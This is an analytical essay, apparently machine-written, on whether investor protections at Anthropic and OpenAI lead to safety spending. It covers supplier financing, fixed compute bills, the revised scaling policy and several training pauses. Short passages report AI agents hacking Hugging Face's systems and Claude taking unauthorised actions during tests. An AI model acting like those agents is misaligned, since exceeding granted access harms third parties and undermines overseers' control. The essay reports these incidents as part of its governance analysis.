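Some of these suppliers also finance Anthropic, on terms that depend on how the business grows. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion on request until the end of 2030, on top of $10 billion of stock it bought under the same agreement. It can defer part of the $20 billion if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of set targets. Anthropic says it has always exceeded them. The public version of the contract omits the targets, so outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic has come to missing one.

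Amazon offered up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each available when Anthropic reaches a computing capacity milestone. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and used its chips. These terms reward Anthropic for expanding. Google's terms are tied to sales, so a delay to one model would affect Google's funding most directly.

Broadcom offered Anthropic up to $42 billion in loans that it can use only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt. If Anthropic borrowed $1 billion for rent, it would owe about $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

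Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest", according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic also warned that a default could limit its use of the loans just when much of the rent came due.

As Zinner points out, the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their non-voting shares do not. SpaceX may have the simplest form of power over Anthropic. Musk controls SpaceX and Grok, a rival AI model, and from early 2027 SpaceX can stop renting its computers to Anthropic on three months' notice, though it would lose up to $3.1 billion a month in rent.

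None of this shows that a supplier has tried to influence Anthropic. Zinner makes the same point about the contracts in general. A company can adjust its plans to keep a supplier happy without being asked, and that would leave no evidence in a contract.

### Staff who own stock

Employees can damage an AI company by leaving, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. Those who own stock lose money when their employer holds back a profitable product. Fortune (2026) expected Anthropic's listing to make hundreds of its employees millionaires. The company's valuation rose almost sixteenfold in just over a year, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion. Some of that increase came from new money invested in the company, so the value of each share rose by less.

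Suppose an engineer owns $3 million of stock and a delay lowers the share price by 10%. The engineer loses $300,000, while Anthropic's trustees lose nothing. If a rival offers the engineer a job, the trustees can't do much to keep the engineer from leaving. Directors who expect many employees to weigh such losses when deciding whether to stay have a reason to avoid the delay, even if no employee complains.

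Stock can also make employees more independent. Someone who has sold $3 million of it can afford to resign over a model they think is dangerous. Before the listing, most of that wealth was hard to turn into cash, so the listing makes it easier for employees to leave for any reason, including because they think the company is too cautious or too reckless.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's employees lose their special voting stock, Class E, if they join a competitor. The rule stops people who now work for a rival from voting on Anthropic's affairs, but it is unlikely to keep anyone from leaving, because losing the stock doesn't cost them any money.

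### Rivals who take customers

Customers can leave much faster than investors can replace a board. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47% in the third, based on figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks part of the slowdown came from a poor run against rivals, when users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions a problem with data retention and a possible summer lull as other possible causes.

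Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, but it shows how quickly customers respond to a model's quality. If Anthropic had held back its best model that quarter, more customers might have left, even without any action by shareholders.

Anthropic also cites competition as a reason not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that most measures to slow frontier development would have to apply to the whole industry. He also says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself. A founder or trustee with no interest in money could accept both arguments, because a company that falls far behind has less influence over how others develop AI.

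### What fixed bills do to a decision to delay

Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. That would not quite cover these commitments, let alone salaries, although revenue is likely to keep growing. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion over about two decades. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private sale.

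Anthropic may not have to pay all of the $900 billion. Zinner warns that some of the contracts allow cancellation and others depend on what suppliers deliver. But Anthropic left out of the figure $125 billion to $150 billion that it expects to pay for more computers using Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

Fixed payments make a delay more expensive. Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion a month and need computers that cost $1.2 billion a month to rent. If the company rents them month by month, a six-month delay loses $12 billion of revenue but saves $7.2 billion of rent, so it costs $4.8 billion. If the company has to pay the rent anyway, the delay costs the full $12 billion. The company could use the idle computers for safety testing or older models, which would reduce the loss.

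If Anthropic missed a revenue target, Google could hold back money just as Anthropic's income fell. If cash ran so low that Anthropic missed its rent, it might have to pay much of Broadcom's lease at once. Choosing directors with no financial interest doesn't protect against this kind of pressure, because they would still have to keep the company solvent for it to pursue its mission.

Renting computing at short notice would leave more room to delay, but Anthropic said it currently costs significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. That spending and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

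Long contracts helped Anthropic while its sales were growing. Computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% of revenue a year later, largely because sales grew faster than the bills it had agreed in advance. If a delay made revenue fall, those bills would take up a larger share of it.

### How money can make a company freer

Anthropic also has a great deal of cash. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion and says its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Adding the $117 billion gives about $248 billion, which would cover commitments at the coming year's rate for about three and a half years with no revenue. A six-month delay is therefore unlikely to bankrupt the company.

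The listing also removed some of the conditions on Anthropic's funding. Google bought $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering, using part of the $20 billion it had promised to provide later. AMD did the same with $2.5 billion. Anthropic therefore received $12.5 billion without first meeting the revenue targets or chip milestones. Investors who compete to buy a company's stock can't easily insist on conditions, because the company can sell to someone else.

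In October three banks and the investment firm Blackstone also agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom technology for Anthropic to lease, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom promised to support the resale value of the equipment, up to the size of the safest part of the loan, so the deal is weaker evidence of lenders' faith in Anthropic than its size suggests.

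Having several suppliers gives Anthropic some bargaining power, because it can place its next order with another if one makes unreasonable demands. The suppliers also need its business, since Anthropic is likely to be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. A supplier that forced Anthropic into default would lose future orders, and any Anthropic stock it owned would fall in value.

Dividing $900 billion in contracts among several suppliers protects Anthropic from a dispute with one of them better than from a drop in revenue. The total is the same, so a drop would make it harder to pay them all. For the next year or two, Anthropic's cash probably matters more than its bills. After that, which matters more depends on whether revenue grows as fast as Anthropic assumed when it signed the contracts.

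### What would show which effect is stronger

The best test would be a long, expensive delay when sales were weak and cash was running down. Anthropic's founders say the company has already delayed its most capable model, but it could afford to because its revenue was growing many times over in a year. Another test may come soon, because Anthropic said in its November filing that it may "imminently" reach the point at which its safety policy treats AI as having dramatically accelerated progress, which would trigger extra safety rules.

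If a delay made Anthropic miss a revenue target and Google deferred the money, that would show that Anthropic can face a funding delay under the contract for being cautious. Paying anyway would suggest that Google cares more about the long-term relationship. Researchers could also check whether developers with less cash spend less time testing similar models before release. They would have to allow for differences in how dangerous the models are and how much each company cares about safety.

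Even that comparison would miss plans that nobody proposed because the company couldn't afford them. Board minutes and internal forecasts might show whether directors considered a longer delay and rejected it because of a payment or funding target. Companies rarely publish these documents, so the first good evidence may come from a lawsuit or government investigation.

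## Does protection from investors lead to spending on safety?

Much AI safety work prevents harm to people who neither own shares in the company nor buy from it, so the company never collects most of the benefit, however long its owners wait. A reusable rocket or a new drug, by contrast, eventually earns money for the company that developed it. People who want founders or trustees to control AI companies often argue that leaders who don't fear investors can pay for work that takes years, including safety research, but this argument leaves out the difference in who benefits.

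### A company that bears 5% of the loss

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing an accident costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion. The company would bear 5% of that, or $50 million, through lawsuits and lost customers. Other people would bear the remaining $950 million. Better safeguards costing $200 million would remove the risk.

The safeguards are worth much more to society than they cost, but they would leave the company $150 million worse off. Having patient owners does little to change this. A manager who thinks only of this year's profit ignores the possible loss. If the accident would happen in five years, shareholders who want an 8% return value avoiding it at about $34 million today. Owners who don't discount the future at all value it at the full $50 million, which is still only a quarter of what the safeguards cost.

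Patience therefore helps only with cheaper safeguards, such as a $40 million programme that keeps business customers from leaving after an accident. A patient owner would pay for a $200 million safeguard out of self-interest only if the company bore at least 20% of the loss.

Courts and lawmakers can make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for keeping existing liability rules and adding regulation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, it would bear at most 5% of the loss, even if a court held it responsible for all of it.

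### Values, power and information

Someone in control has to care about the 95% of the expected harm that falls on outsiders. The safeguards would cost a founder with 10% of the stock $15 million and spare outsiders $950 million of expected harm. A founder willing to give up at least 1.6 cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm will approve them, which doesn't take much altruism. The threshold falls to about 0.3 cents for a founder with 2% of the stock, and a trustee with no stock needs hardly any altruism.

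Freedom to spend on safety is a better argument for founder control and mission locks than patience is. Most people care a little about strangers, and these arrangements can let founders and trustees act on that concern where shareholders might vote the spending down. But whether they do depends on who they are, and no charter can guarantee who they will be.

Directors with good intentions also need enough power to carry them out. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but they could not keep him out once the staff threatened to leave.

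Controllers also have to know about the risk. If executives tell the founder that the chance of an accident is 0.1% instead of 1%, the founder will estimate the expected loss at $100 million rather than $1 billion. Even a founder who cares about strangers as much as about themselves would then refuse to spend $200 million to prevent the accident.

### Leaders who race out of conviction

Freedom from investors can also make a company less careful. Suppose the safeguards would delay the launch, and the founder would pay $100 million to beat a rival. The founder would then approve the safeguards only if they valued a dollar of harm to strangers at about 12 cents or more, up from 1.6 cents.

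Altruism, like vanity, can push a founder to move fast. A founder who thinks a careless rival would do more harm will see speed as a way to improve safety. Amodei's version of this argument is a "Race to the Top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its practices, partly because they compete for the same staff. He says this works better for the company in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

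Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade if the best practices are still far from good enough. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company can set an example without being in the lead. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute has criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build better AI.

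Impatient investors might even slow such a race. Investors objected to Meta's capital spending in 2022 and 2025. If they had been able to replace Mark Zuckerberg, they might have held back his AI spending, though they might also have cut safety work.

A leader who races out of conviction and one who is cautious can both say they put the mission first, so their actions when caution was expensive are more informative than their statements. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told ABC News that the real test of Anthropic's structure comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

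### What Anthropic gave up

Time magazine reported in 2024 that Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting a race. OpenAI then took the lead in the consumer market. Holding Claude back may be the most expensive safety decision Anthropic has made, and it came before the Long-Term Benefit Trust existed.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better documented. The company signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Huamani's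 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei refused to back down.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a judge in California called one supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their defence work.

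The contract was worth about four days of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. Losing business from defence contractors could cost far more, but nobody has published a figure. The refusal also brought in some customers. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. An ordinary board could have defended the refusal as good for the brand, so the episode is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders will defy a government than that they needed protection from shareholders to do so.

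### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In the same month, Anthropic weakened its main safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards the company must have before its models reach each new level of capability. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. On 24 February 2026 it published a third version without that promise.

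Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy started from strict safeguards and let Anthropic loosen them if rivals did not have similar ones. The new policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also added regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments".

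The timing of one change looks convenient. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company said on 10 February that its newest model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out. Reaching that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

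Anthropic cited competition as its reason for weakening its safety promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Investors may have wanted the change too, but a company with no shareholders could have given the same reason. Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a similar clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

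Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would keep the promise to pause, and came to see the new policy as more honest. They also suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would have let outsiders check whether Anthropic's protection from investors leads to more spending on safety.

### The delay of November 2026

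On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

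Amodei also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. This restriction is small, but it applies to the self-improvement that Anthropic told investors is vital to its business.

Anthropic hasn't said what the delay will cost. Its third-quarter sales were about $1.3 billion a week, so if the model would have raised sales by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in sales, or eight times the value of the Pentagon contract. The company took this step alone, although it had called in its prospectus for most measures of this kind to apply to the whole industry.

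Shareholders get some of the benefit, because a thief who copied the model would take the company's most valuable asset. A patient investor might have approved the part of the delay spent on preventing theft. The part spent on alignment and the pause in releases are better evidence that Anthropic gives up money to protect outsiders, although misbehaving models also drive customers away.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

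In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, who later voted to dismiss Altman, led the team with another researcher, Jan Leike. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and the team was to use its share over four years. If OpenAI had ten times as much computing power by 2027, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the total.

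Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The nonprofit had full legal control of the company throughout.

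In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

OpenAI became more willing to slow down after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. On 18 August it said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It paused some training for two weeks. It also began rewriting its safety framework after finding that its Astra system might have reached a critical level of hacking ability (Kanchwala, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), and versions of Astra are now on sale.

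In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing power from training to safety, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). That is a large amount for a company of OpenAI's size, but OpenAI hasn't said how long the shift will last or how much it was spending on safety before, so outsiders can't compare it with the 2023 promise.

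Anthropic reacted similarly after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. It stopped using its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had started moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work in April, months before it disclosed the incidents, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The teams had to meet set security targets before returning to their old jobs.

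More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were not enough.

### Who made these decisions

Executives announced nearly all of these choices. The table lists what is publicly known about the part that overseers played.

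| Choice | Who decided or announced it | Known part played by a trust or nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Anthropic's leaders | None; the trust did not exist |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Dario Amodei | None |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | The board, under Anthropic's own rules | The rules require the board to consult the trust; its advice is not public |
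| Anthropic pauses some training, summer 2026 | The company | None |
| Anthropic delays training and pauses releases, November 2026 | Dario Amodei | None |
| OpenAI promises 20% of its computing power and doesn't deliver it, 2023–2024 | OpenAI's leaders | None |
| OpenAI pauses training and moves computing power to safety, August–September 2026 | The company; Mark Chen described the shift | None |

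There is no public case in which Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit made the company spend more on safety than its executives wanted. This is weak evidence that the overseers did nothing, because boards meet in private. Dario Amodei may have consulted Anthropic's trustees about the Pentagon, or expected their support. A trust that chooses good directors might also never need to step in.

The founders' role is better documented. Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's seven founders, made or announced the company's most prominent choices. But the Pentagon refusal and the weaker safety policy both came in February, before trust-appointed directors held a majority of the board in April and before the founders received their 50.1% of the vote, so neither protection can explain them.

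*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust* (2023) contains the rule on consulting the trust. The 2026 version of the policy gives the trust a stronger role when Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model partly because rivals' models already pose much of the same danger. The board and the trust must both approve the report that makes this argument. Since April, the trust can also ask for outside reviews of risk reports, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. These powers could give trustees the information they need, but the board can change the policy that grants them.

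It is less clear who decides on an ordinary release. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an internal group at OpenAI gives advice, the chief executive or someone he names decides, and the nonprofit's safety committee can overrule the decision. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly leaves such a decision to the board.

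For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers told Mills they fear executives will choose profit over safety.

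Anthropic replied that it may hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned the training delay, while OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills's sources are anonymous and may not be typical. But they work at two companies whose shareholders can't replace the board. If they are right about their executives, this protection has not removed the temptation to put profit first.

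### Comparing them with ordinary companies

Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund. They include Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, where each share has one vote, as well as Meta and xAI, which are controlled by their founders and get poor safety ratings. A company evidently doesn't need protection from investors to publish a framework, and publishing one doesn't make a company careful. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now draw on these frameworks, which should make companies' written promises more alike, regardless of who controls the companies.

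Comparing companies' safety spending would be more useful, but AI developers don't publish comparable safety budgets. They would also have to agree on what counts as safety spending, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some dangers and also makes the model easier to sell.

Pauses in training are also hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some training after accidents involving their own most advanced models. Amazon and Microsoft may have had less reason to stop, because they have mostly sold other developers' leading models alongside their own.

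### Too few companies, too many differences

Even good spending data would leave a selection problem like the one in research on dual-class shares. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and then designed the trust. If they also spend more on safety, the trust may not be the cause, since their concern about safety could explain both the trust and the spending.

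The companies differ in other ways that affect safety. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may pay more for a model they can trust, while OpenAI has a much larger consumer business. SpaceX's AI division lost money while trying to catch up. There are only five large American developers and at least as many important differences between them, so almost any explanation of their safety records will fit the evidence.

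Following one company over time removes some of these differences, but the technology has changed too quickly for a clean comparison. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when the trust's directors did not yet have a majority, and delayed a model after they did. The trust might have made the company more careful. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI began advancing drastically faster around the summer of 2026, which would give any chief executive a reason to slow down. OpenAI, which has a different structure, also changed course in those months.

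Anthropic and OpenAI responded similarly, which suggests that accidents and worried staff affected their decisions more than the details of either structure did. Because both companies have some kind of mission lock, the comparison doesn't show whether having one mattered. To test that, researchers would need to see how long an ordinary company, whose shareholders can vote out the board, stops training after a similar accident.
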